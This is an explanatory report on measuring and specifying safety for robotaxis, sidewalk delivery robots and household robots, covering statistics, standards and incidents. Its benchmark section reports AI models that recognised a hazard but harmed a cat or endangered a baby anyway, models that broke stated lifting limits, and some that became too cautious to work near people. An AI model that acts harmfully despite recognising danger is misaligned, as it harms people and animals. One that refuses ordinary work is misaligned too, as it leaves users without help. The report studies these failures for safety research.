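Waymo has maintained that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Both claims depend on how many loading school buses the cars encountered, and Waymo has not published that number.

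The Austin district told NHTSA that five more incidents had occurred in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, Axios reported. The update did not reach every car until November 17, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old version. Waymo could check this in its logs, which record the software each car was running.

NHTSA's finding is consistent with a repair that reduced the rate of violations, because the defect lasted only about two months before the repair, and almost a year passed between the repair and the query. For example, if there were 12 violations in the about 36 school days before the repair and 20 in the about 175 after it, most would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. Waymo's fleet also grew, so the rate per bus encountered would have fallen further. These violation counts are only an illustration,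 because the published reports don't include NHTSA's count.

The later incidents may also have other causes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, which the update was never meant to prevent. An engineer checking the new software could reasonably leave this incident out, but a regulator who wants to know whether children are safer should count it.

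### How many quiet days are enough

Waymo would have needed months to show that the repair had worked, even if no violations had followed it. Its cars received 12 citations at school buses in the 50 days between September 25 and November 14, 2025, or 0.24 a day.

To show that the repair has cut the rate by at least 90%, Waymo has to rule out any rate above 0.024 a day. The Poisson formula used for test miles also works for days. At exactly 0.024 citations a day, the chance of getting through n days without one is e^(−0.024n). This falls to 5% when

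n = 3 ÷ 0.024 = 125 days

So after 125 comparable days with no citations, Waymo could claim a 90% reduction with 95% confidence. Smaller claims take less time:

| Reduction to be shown | Days without a citation |
|---|---|
| Any reduction at all | 13 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 125 |
| 99% | 1,250 |

A single citation during the wait would not disprove a 90% reduction, but it would raise the total needed to about 198 days.

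This calculation treats the old rate of 0.24 as exact, although 12 citations in 50 days could be partly bad luck. To allow for that, imagine that the rate really did fall to a tenth. Over T days after the repair, the cars would expect as many citations as in T/10 days before it. The chance that all 12 citations came from the earlier period would be

(50 ÷ (50 + T/10))^12

This reaches 5% at about 142 days, so a careful analyst would wait a couple of weeks longer.

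### School holidays and growing fleets

The days also have to be comparable, so a test involving school buses should count school days. The 50 days before the repair included about 36 school days, so the cars received roughly one citation every three school days. The 125-day test therefore needs to cover about 90 school days. A test of 125 calendar days starting on November 17, 2025 would have ended on March 22, 2026 and included only about 70 school days, after excluding weekends, Thanksgiving, the winter break and probably a spring break.

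The problem is worse in summer. A company that repaired such a fault in early June would see no recurrence until August, even if the repair had not worked.

A growing fleet distorts the count in the other direction. If a repair halves the chance of illegally passing each bus but the fleet doubles, the number of citations stays the same and the repair appears to have failed. Measuring citations per encounter with a loading school bus solves both problems. Suppose the cars met 200 loading buses a day before the repair, or 7,200 over 36 school days, and received one citation for every 600 encounters. A 90% reduction would mean at most one citation per 6,000 encounters, and showing it would take 18,000 encounters without a citation. That would take 90 school days at 200 encounters a day, or 60 if the fleet grows and meets 300 buses a day.

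Citation counts can still mislead when enforcement changes. They may rise while violations fall if a district puts cameras on more of its buses after the repair. If police stop writing tickets because they expect the recall to solve the problem, the repair will look more effective than it is. The company's logs are a more consistent record, provided the software recognises the buses.

### Incidents that come in clusters

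A long period without incidents can be misleading, as the freeway repair shows. Waymo's cars had 13 closed-lane incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, or 0.34 a day. They returned to freeways on June 25, and the next incident in the public accounts of the second recall came 98 days later, on October 1. If the rate had fallen by only 90%, the chance of a gap that long would have been about 3.5%. The repair would have passed the test used for school buses, but eleven incidents followed in the next 40 days.

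The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but these were not. The 13 incidents happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same or similar closures. If each day counts as one event, the old rate was 0.08 a day, and a 90% lower rate would still give a 46% chance of 98 days without an incident. Waymo would have needed about 380 such days to claim a 90% reduction.

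The comparison is rough. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If most of its freeway service returned only in late July, the real quiet period was closer to ten weeks. The fleet and its software may also have changed by October, so some of the autumn incidents could have come from a new fault.

Waiting 380 days before returning to freeways would be impractical and wouldn't test the repair, because cars that stay off freeways never encounter freeway closures. It would be better for California to ask how many separate closures updated cars have passed with safety drivers aboard, at different sites and with different cone layouts. Twenty cars passing the same roadworks on one night would count as little more than one test.

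## Delivery robots on sidewalks and crossings

A delivery robot can stop in a much shorter distance than a robotaxi. At 6 km/h (just under 4 mph), with a response time of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 2 m/s², it stops within about 1.2 metres. Its designers can therefore prevent most collisions by making it stop whenever somebody comes too close.

But stopping also causes problems on a sidewalk. Pedestrians are harder to predict than cars, which mostly keep to lanes. They turn round, step sideways to look in a shop window and let go of small children, and a robot that stopped for all of them would be in somebody's way for much of the day. A pedestrian looking at a phone can trip over a stopped robot. If it stops on a kerb ramp, a wheelchair user may be unable to get off the road. When a robot crosses a road, it is so low that a driver may not see it behind a parked car.

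### How the robots drive and cross roads

Starship Technologies, which Ahti Heinla of Estonia and Janus Friis of Denmark founded in 2014, is one of the oldest operators. An early version of its robot had six wheels and nine "eyes" and carried up to 10 kg, according to the law firm Njord Law. When Starship agreed to deliver for Uber Eats, estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* gave its total as over nine million deliveries in seven countries. The total has since passed ten million. These are the four main operators, with the most recent fleet sizes they had announced by the end of 2025:

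| Company | How its robots sense and drive | Announced fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Starship | Cameras, radar and ultrasound, at about walking pace | More than 2,700 |
| Serve Robotics | Cameras, lidar and ultrasound, with newer models capable of 11 mph | 2,000 |
| Coco | Remote pilots at first, with more automation later | More than 1,000 |
| Avride | Cameras and lidar | More than 100 at Ohio State University alone |

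All four planned to expand in 2026, so the fleets are probably larger now.

To cross a road, a robot typically follows its stored route to a mapped crossing, stops before the kerb, and checks the traffic and any pedestrian signal. It then either sets off by itself or waits for a remote operator to decide.

Starship describes its robots as 99% autonomous. If that is a share of distance, the other 1% of a two-mile trip is about 32 metres, roughly the width of two roads. A 99% autonomous robot could therefore have a person in charge at every dangerous moment, or it could cross every road alone and need help only when it gets stuck. Passers-by provide some of that help. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes a diplomat who freed a robot stuck in snow after it asked him for help in a synthesised voice.

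### Pedestrian or vehicle

More than 20 American states have passed laws on delivery robots, which they call personal delivery devices. Many of these laws give the robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian but require it to yield to people on foot. The limits vary widely. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds (about 250 kg) unloaded to travel at up to 12 mph among pedestrians. San Francisco's 2017 rules limited test robots to 3 mph and required a person to stay within 30 feet of them. Toronto banned sidewalk robots in 2021.

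In March 2017, Estonia's parliament received a bill to create a separate legal category for delivery robots, and it passed the bill that June. According to Njord Law, a natural person controls the robot, and at that time Starship's control centre had someone for each robot who could see its movements.

Estonia treats remotely driven taxis similarly. After a taxi crash in Tallinn in July 2026, IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* explained that the law regards the remote operator, who was about 15 km away, as the driver with full responsibility. That operator was steering the taxi, but when a robot drives itself almost all the way, it is much harder to identify who was driving at a given second.

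### The Tallinn crash

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, a Starship robot working for the delivery company Bolt entered a crossing on a red light at the intersection of Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn. A city bus driver and other road users had noticed it approaching. The driver braked hard, causing standing passengers to fall, but the bus still hit the robot. The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport (TLT), said up to nine passengers were injured. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) relays TLT's account from the Estonian public broadcaster ERR.

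Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed poor evening light and an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic lights, which he said had interfered with the robot's decision-making, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese report based on Argentine coverage. He also said that a light sensor had not worked properly and that the company would concentrate on fixing it.

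He also said that two sets of signals lined up from the robot's position. IT之家 describes these as bus and vehicle signals. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a private register of robot incidents, describes them as pedestrian and vehicle signals. If the robot mistook a vehicle signal for its own, that would be an interpretation fault, and a very dangerous one. Vehicles crossing a pedestrian's path usually have a green light when the pedestrian has a red one, so a robot that reads the wrong signal will tend to set off while traffic is moving.

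The date may have mattered too, because October 26 was the first working day after Estonia put its clocks back. At 6 p.m. the sun had been down for more than an hour, whereas a week earlier it was just setting at that time. A robot that had used this crossing safely in every evening rush hour since the spring might never have done so in full darkness with the advertisement lit. Starship has not raised this possibility but could check it against its logs.

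Starship rerouted its robots to avoid the junction while it investigated. This is a sensible interim measure, like Waymo's map changes for floods, but it covers only one junction. Other crossings in Tallinn have bright signs behind their signals, and the company can't manually exclude them from routes until someone has checked each one from a robot's height.

In an earlier crash in the city, in April 2020, a delivery robot ran into the right wheel of a bus that was turning in the Mustamäe district. Nobody was hurt.

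### Whether the robot left the scene

TLT said the robot left before the police arrived. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a TLT official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The company said that a participant in an accident who leaves without meeting the legal obligations may be committing an offence.

Aaviksoo denied that the robot had fled. IT之家 reported him as saying that it stayed for about ten minutes and then contacted support staff, who had it moved off the road. According to The Machine Record, Starship said its telemetry (the data the robot sends back) showed that the robot had been moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The two accounts differ on whether the robot waited before or after it was moved. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026)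 reports that a camera on the bus recorded the collision, which pushed the robot across the road. That video and the robot's position data should settle most of the dispute.

Even if Starship's account is correct, and although moving out of the traffic was reasonable, the robot should not have left after a few minutes. People had been injured, the police needed to examine the robot, and the injured passengers needed to know who had operated it. Its sensors could not have detected people lying on the floor of a bus, so its software could not judge how serious the crash was. A safer rule would keep a robot at the roadside after any contact with a vehicle until someone at the company had spoken to the driver or the police.

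Andrei Novikov, a member of TLT's management board, told ERR's Russian-language channel the next day that the police would have to establish what had happened and why the robot drove away. The police do not appear to have published a finding.

### Why a limit on contact force would have missed the harm

One natural safety objective for a small robot is to limit how hard it can hit somebody. For a 35 kg robot at 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s, the energy of motion is

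E = ½mv² = ½ × 35 × 1.67² ≈ 49 joules

That is about the energy of a 5 kg bag of potatoes dropped from a height of one metre. It can hurt, but it is tiny compared with the energies in road traffic. The robot that Pennsylvania's law allows would have about 3,600 joules at 12 mph, more than 70 times as much.

In Tallinn, the energy that injured people came from the bus, so a softer, lighter robot would have caused the same injuries. Suppose a bus brakes at 5 m/s² and a 70 kg passenger who isn't holding on stumbles two metres forward before hitting a pole. The passenger hits the pole at about 4.5 m/s relative to the bus, with 700 joules of kinetic energy, 14 times as much as the robot had.

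Counting only collisions would not have helped either, because a robot can endanger bus passengers without being hit. A bus travelling at 40 km/h, with a driver who takes one second to react, needs about 52 metres to stop at 1.5 m/s², which most standing passengers can cope with. At 5 m/s² it needs about 23 metres. If a robot enters the road 30 metres ahead, the driver can stop in time only by braking hard enough to throw standing passengers to the floor, and the company's log would still show a completed delivery.

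A better objective for crossings is that the robot never makes another road user brake hard or swerve. This covers both the bus in Tallinn and a cyclist who falls while avoiding a robot.

As a second safeguard in line with the objective, the robot could wait at an apparent green light until every approaching vehicle had stopped or clearly begun to slow. A misread signal would then be much less dangerous. If the robot misreads one signal in 10,000 and fails to notice an approaching vehicle one time in 1,000, both errors would occur together once in 10 million crossings, provided they are independent. They may not be, because darkness and glare affect both checks. Radar would help because bright advertisements don't disturb it.

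The trip would be slower, because the robot would lose a few seconds of each green light and might have to wait for the next one at some busy junctions. A person would find that irritating, but the delay is acceptable for a food delivery.

### People knocked down

A robot moving with only 49 joules of kinetic energy can seriously injure a frail person by knocking them over. When a 60 kg person falls from standing, their centre of mass drops by about 0.8 metres, which releases about 470 joules, nearly ten times the robot's energy.

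In a lawsuit against Starship in Arizona, a 73-year-old woman alleges that one of the company's robots pushed her to the ground in 2023 and then rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has established these facts. If the allegations are true, the repeated contact is more worrying than the first, because it would suggest that the robot lost track of a person lying close to it and kept moving, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco. Such a fault would be easy to guard against. A robot that has just bumped into something can stay still until a remote operator has looked through its cameras, and waiting for a minute on a sidewalk would rarely endanger anyone.

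Speed makes a large difference when the robot strikes somebody directly. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which a service robot hit dummies at 3.1 m/s (6.9 mph). The researchers estimated these risks from the measurements:

| Injury | Who | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious chest injury | Child | 50% |
| Serious neck injury | Child | 20% |
| Serious head injury | Child | 14% |
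| Broken shinbone | Adult | 33% |

A child fares much worse than an adult because the robot hits the child's chest and head instead of the legs. These percentages don't apply directly to every delivery robot, since mass and shape matter as well as speed. But the same robot has about three and a half times as much kinetic energy at 3.1 m/s as at 6 km/h. Pennsylvania's limit of 12 mph is about 1.7 times the speed in the test. That limit may be acceptable on an empty path, but it is hard to justify next to a playground.

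### Obstruction as a safety failure

In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot on the curb ramp ahead of her. She wrote that she was stuck in the road as the traffic light changed and had to force her way onto the sidewalk. The university temporarily suspended the robots.

The robot was meeting its objective of avoiding collisions while it waited on the ramp to cross. The ramp was a suitable place to wait because it was off the road and level with the crossing, but the designers had not accounted for people who could only get off the road by using the ramp.

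A few centimetres can decide whether someone gets past. American accessibility standards generally require a clear width of 36 inches (91 cm) for a wheelchair. A robot 55 cm wide that stops in the middle of a 1.5 metre sidewalk leaves less than half a metre on each side. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 95 cm, which is just enough. An engineer could write this as a rule:

always (if stationary, then clear width ≥ 91 cm, or moving again within 5 seconds)

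The rule needs an exception for a robot that has just hit somebody, which should stay where it is. A robot that has broken down, for example with a dead battery, can't follow the rule. The company then has to send someone to move it, and a city could reasonably set a time limit for that.

Moving robots can obstruct people too. In 2025, a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, posted a video in which a Serve robot cut across his path and stopped, and the two collided. Two machines moving at similar speeds can easily block each other this way, as each reacts to the other and both choose the same side. A robot that picks one side early and stays on it is easier to pass than one that keeps making small corrections.

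**Emergency scenes.** In September 2022, a Serve robot drove through a police crime scene in Los Angeles after somebody lifted the tape for it. The company said a remote operator was supervising the robot and chose to proceed. Remote operators have a limited view of a scene, and lifted tape can look like permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but a robot that stopped between an ambulance and a patient could have caused far more harm than a 49-joule collision.

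### Cars, trains and glass

Cars sometimes hit delivery robots. In 2021 a Ford Escape hit a Starship robot at the University of Kentucky, and techyes' *Starship delivery robot kentucky car accident* noted that the robot appeared to have had the right of way. The robot returned to the sidewalk with one or two damaged wheels. In 2020 a woman in Frisco, Texas, complained about a collision between a Starship robot and her car. Having the right of way gives a robot little protection, so a cautious operator would have it act as if drivers had not seen it.

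In January 2026, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on a level crossing. Coco blamed a hardware failure. Stopping is a robot's usual minimal risk condition, but on railway tracks it may be the worst option. A train driver who brakes hard for a robot also puts passengers at risk, as the bus driver in Tallinn did. The simplest remedy is to plan routes that avoid railways. Where that isn't possible, a robot could check its motors and battery before it starts across, and its operator should have the railway's emergency number ready.

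Robots have also driven into bus shelters and shattered the glass, in Chicago and elsewhere. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, attributes the crashes to failures in the robots' navigation and mentions no injuries. Most sensors have difficulty detecting glass, because laser pulses pass through it and cameras capture whatever is behind it. Ultrasound reflects off glass, so a robot with an ultrasonic sensor has some chance of detecting a pane in time. Operators can also put bus shelters on the robots' maps, since the shelters stay in the same place for years.

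### Who counts the incidents

The United States has no national crash-reporting scheme for sidewalk robots. NHTSA's crash-reporting order arguably excludes them, and police seldom write crash reports because most incidents involve no car. State laws commonly require brakes, lights at night, a label with the operator's contact details and about $100,000 of liability insurance. The label and insurance help an injured person make a claim, but none of these rules produce crash statistics.

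Cities fill part of the gap through permits, which can cap the number of robots, specify the streets they may use, and require the company to share data or report incidents. These records stay with each city, much as robotaxi records stay with each state, and some state laws limit what a city may demand.

Everyone else depends on the press. The Machine Record's entry on Tallinn cites four news and blog reports and no document from a regulator or a court. Such a register is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it over-represents incidents that someone filmed. News outlets on several continents will report a robot crashing into a bus, but nobody will record one blocking a ramp for three minutes on a quiet street unless the person it delayed complains.

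The ten million deliveries don't show outsiders how safe the robots are either. If each delivery involves four road crossings, and one crossing in a million forces a driver to brake hard, this would have happened 40 times so far. The public might have heard about one or two of those events.

Researchers at Northern Arizona University filmed delivery robots on campus and measured post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Shorter times mean closer calls. Researchers can collect this data without the company's help, and it includes conflicts that end without contact. It doesn't include obstruction, because a wheelchair user who waits behind a parked robot never comes close to hitting it.

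### Testing crossings and sidewalks

An operator or a city could test each of these objectives separately:

| Objective | What to count | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross only on the right signal | Red-light crossings per signalled crossing | Replay and supervised runs at dusk and at night, with bright signs behind the signals |
| Don't make others brake hard | Hard braking by others per crossing | Video from a sample of junctions |
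| Keep the way clear | Minutes with less than 91 cm free | Trips by wheelchair users and people with canes |
| Stay still after contact | Share of staged contacts in which the robot waits | A dummy lying close to the robot, partly below its cameras |

As in the school bus example, it takes 300,000 signalled crossings without a violation to show that robots cross on red less than once in 100,000 such crossings. A fleet of 100 robots that each make 60 a day would make that many crossings in 50 days.

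That total would still be weak evidence about the junction in Tallinn. If only one crossing in 200 has a bright sign behind its signal after dark, the 300,000 include 1,500 of them. Even with no violations, the company could rule out only a failure rate above one in 500 at those places. It should instead list the difficult junctions first and send supervised robots to them repeatedly, in different weather and at different hours. It should repeat the tests after every software release and when the evenings get darker.

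A city knows its traffic signals better than a delivery company does, and could give operators the timing of each light so that a robot can check what its cameras detect against what the signal is supposed to show. Because the city's data could also be delayed or wrong, the robot should cross only when both sources show green, and stay on the kerb and call for help when they disagree. This wouldn't work at junctions with old equipment.

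Obstruction is easier to test than crossing, so companies have less excuse for neglecting it. If 100 robots each wait at 20 kerb ramps a day for 30 seconds, they occupy ramps for 1,000 minutes a day. An operator can calculate this time from position data it already has, and could cut most of it by moving the waiting points a metre or two to the side.

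## Specifying safety for robots outside traffic

Safety is easier to specify for road vehicles than for robots that clear tables or carry linen round a hospital, because road vehicles have a written traffic code, a mapped operating domain with limits, a human crash rate for comparison, and compulsory reports. Robots outside traffic have only parts of these, and home robots have the least.

| On the road | In a factory or warehouse | In a home, ward or shop |
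|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | Machine standards and site rules | Machine standards, but no code of conduct |
| Mapped streets | A fixed floor plan and trained staff | Furniture that moves, and visitors of any age |
| Crashes per mile | Workplace injury rates | Injury counts, but no count of tasks |
| Reports of each crash | Reports of severe injuries to workers | Reports of dangerous product defects |

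Outside traffic, warehouses are the setting most like a road, because their managers can mark lanes and keep the public out. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) contrasts such structured sites with homes, where risks are unpredictable. It tests whether AI models notice unsafe robot actions in 438 household cases.

Good records of household injuries exist. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used data from a US system in which about 100 hospitals report some 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short description. But calculating an injury rate also requires a count of how often people do the task. If 10,000 Americans a year burned themselves while clearing a table, and 130 million households cleared one twice a day, there would be one burn per 9.5 million clearings. By the Poisson method used for test miles, a robot would have to complete about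 28 million clearings without a burn to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each clearing a table twice a day, would take almost four years.

American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital stay within 24. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could cause substantial harm. Neither employers nor manufacturers have to report whether automated software was in control, which is the first thing companies must establish under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

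### Limits on force and speed

Factory robots traditionally worked behind fences. A robot that works beside people has to limit how hard it can hit them, and the main standard for this is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that the 2025 revision took its contact limits unchanged from an earlier document. The revision also stopped treating any robot as safe for collaboration in itself, so a company has to verify the whole application, including the tool on the end of the arm.

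The limits come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The standard allows at least twice as much force in an impact that lasts less than half a second.

The energy limit for a blunt blow to a hand that is free to move is 0.49 joules, which is meant to prevent pain. A 35 kg delivery robot moving at 6 km/h has about 100 times that much kinetic energy. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) calculated a worst case of 0.295 joules for a factory robot that uses learned software, which is within the limit.

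The energy that goes into the hand depends on both masses:

E = ½ × (m × M ÷ (m + M)) × v²

Here m is the effective mass of the robot's moving part, M is the mass of the hand and v is the robot's speed. If m is 10 kg and M is 0.6 kg, the robot reaches the limit at 1.3 m/s. But a hand trapped against a table can't move away, so it behaves like an enormous mass. The formula becomes ½mv², and the robot reaches the limit at 0.31 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard's speed formula does not explicitly include this case, although the standard does set lower force limits for sustained contact.

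The standard also has a simpler option, which counts any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed. In their example, a trapped hand would absorb more than 0.49 joules if the robot's effective mass were above about 16 kg.

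These limits are much less useful in a home. The people in the Mainz tests were adults, and ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to adults who don't work there. The factory robot's tool stayed between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, which made contact with an adult's head unlikely. A five-year-old is about 1.1 metres tall, so her head would be within that range.

Contact limits also don't account for what the robot is carrying, unless the object is sharp. A robot could burn a child by handing them a hot pan, even if the contact energy was far below 0.49 joules.

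### Home robots and walking robots

A separate standard, ISO 13482, has covered personal-care robots since 2014. In June 2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting final approval. The replacement extends the scope to personal and commercial service robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's objection that the update calls for makers to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together.

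This approach is defensible because no single speed limit would suit both a vacuum cleaner and a machine that lifts patients out of bed. But it lets each maker set its own limits and judge whether it has met them, a weakness that critics also see in safety cases.

A more basic problem for walking robots is that an emergency stop normally cuts the power. This leaves an arm bolted to the floor in a safe state, but *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's article in Machine Design, warns that a walking robot would fall over, perhaps causing more harm than the original hazard. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, over a thousand times the energy limit for a hand.

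A better minimal risk condition would be for the robot to kneel or sit before switching off. That takes time, and it won't work if the motors have failed. Warehouse staff can avoid a falling robot by staying further away than it is tall, but a narrow kitchen doesn't have room for that.

According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it covers only industrial environments.

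The European Union's Machinery Regulation will be legally binding from January 20, 2027. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning with evolving behaviour. Some machines with such functions must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year in case authorities request it. These records will help investigators somewhat, but the regulation won't produce public reports like NHTSA's. It is debatable whether a network that stopped learning before sale counts as "evolving". Manufacturers can avoid the question by using conventional software for the safety function.

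### Testing robots that take spoken instructions

Some newer robots can attempt almost any household task someone describes. Some of these robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and the instruction directly into movement. Others use a general AI model such as GPT-6 Astra, which interprets the images and issues commands such as "pick" and "place". Engineers can't list every dangerous instruction in advance, so researchers test whether the model can recognise danger without such a list.

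Google DeepMind named its semantic safety benchmark ASIMOV, after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey laws written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version. Jindal and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with limits on what the robot may do.

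The three leading models as of September 2025 identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging whether an action would make things safer or more dangerous was only 74%. When researchers gave models a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to suitable objects, the models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but all of these tests measure a model's answers without having a robot act on them.

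Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, found that a good answer is weak evidence of good behaviour. They built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, so the robot should refuse. In one, somebody asks it to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. GPT-6 Astra called this risky when asked, but when it controlled the robot it closed the door and hit the cat. These are the results for five of the twelve general models, using three reworded versions of each instruction:

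| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused it for safety | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Qwen did little harm because it failed at almost every task it attempted, so its low harm rate is not evidence of safety. The vision-language-action models had low harm rates for the same reason. When the researchers trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless versions of the tasks, its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

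In 48.7% of the harmful runs by the general models, the model's written reasoning had no mention of the victim or the hazard. In another 16.3%, the model identified a danger but went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, put medicine next to a baby while taking care not to bump into the baby. Poisoning was the hardest category, with harm in 61.1% of runs, probably because putting a bottle down looks harmless. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings cut the overall harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

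These percentages are evidence of the gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. They don't predict accident rates in homes, because every scene was deliberately built around a hazard and the simulator had no real heat or breakage.

Refusal is also a crude kind of safety, because people often still need the job done, but in a safer way. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that call for a safer method in a benchmark called RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. In one, the robot has to move a cup around a laptop instead of over it. Across six leading models, harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. On the real arm, some models instead became too cautious to work when people were nearby.

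Google DeepMind added its own test of robots in action, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*) wrote that the company's new supervising model stops a humanoid when somebody comes near.

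Google DeepMind's terms are more cautious. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bars users from using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the feature that stops the robot for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Both positions are sensible because a benchmark tests the model, not the finished robot. *ARC* (2026) makes this point about the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

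### A verified controller around a learned one

As in some driving software, a learned model can propose movements while a much simpler program, small enough to prove correct, checks them.

A common version uses a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as quick to compute and minimally invasive. Let h be the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle, minus a safety gap of 20 centimetres. The checker requires

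rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If α is 2 per second, an arm 50 centimetres outside the gap may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at the edge of the gap the arm must stop approaching. When the learned model outputs a faster approach, the checker substitutes the nearest movement that satisfies the rule.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a filter of this kind around π0.5 that covers the whole arm and anything it grips. Collision-free runs rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. It still collided in about one run in 11. The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot has measured its surroundings correctly and the arm moves as commanded, so some of the assumptions presumably failed.

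Thumm and colleagues use a different check, which allows contact if it is gentle enough. Many times a second, their program adds a complete stop to the end of the robot's next short movement. It then works out everywhere the robot and each part of a person's body could be until the robot has stopped. If they can't touch, or if any contact would stay below the energy limit, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The robot therefore always has a safe stop available, much as a car under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety always has room to brake.

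The proof assumes that a tracking system follows the person's position within a known error, that no part of the body approaches at more than 1.6 m/s, and that nobody deliberately moves into a painful contact. These assumptions are fair for a trained worker, but a child may move faster. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a child running at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) covers 1.1 metres in that time, while the proof allows for only 0.64 metres.

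A collision checker also wouldn't stop a robot from leaving medicine beside a baby. Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of danger by checking the instruction, each action, and any step that can't be undone, such as opening the gripper. A fast AI model gives each one a safety score, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. Harm fell for all six planning models, and four of them did no harm on the real arm. This is promising, but 13 tasks without harm would still be consistent with a true harm rate of one in five. The safety score also comes from a learned model, so nobody can prove that it is right.

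### Clearing a table beside a child and a hot pan

Suppose someone tells a one-armed kitchen robot to clear the table and leaves the room. The table holds plates, a glass and a pan that came off the stove five minutes ago, and a three-year-old is standing within reach of the pan. Refusing the task would leave her beside the pan, whereas refusing is always the safe choice in the scenes that Chang and colleagues built.

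The objective could take the form of two rules:

always (if the robot is carrying a pan that may be hot, then the pan is at least 1 metre from the child)

always (if the robot puts down a pan that may be hot, then the pan is out of her reach)

Whether a pan "may be hot" is difficult to establish, because an ordinary camera can't measure temperature. In one RoboRisk task, the robot is told to move a pan that is being heated, and later to put it in the user's hands. An engineer could have the robot treat any pan as hot for 30 minutes after it leaves the stove, unless a heat sensor shows otherwise. The robot would also need a safe assumption about pans it hasn't been watching.

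A sensible ranking would put burns first, then hard contact, broken dishes and finally an uncleared table. This doesn't settle what to do with the pan, because lifting it and leaving it could both burn her. Suppose the chance that she grabs it is one in 100 per minute, and the chance that lifting it burns her is one in 200. Waiting for an adult is better only if one arrives within 30 seconds. But if the robot can slide the pan to the far side of the table with a risk of one in 2,000, it should do that unless an adult will arrive within three seconds. The ranking is useful only if the planner includes sliding the pan among its options. The first rule must also change to cover lifting the pan but allow the robot to slide it away from her.

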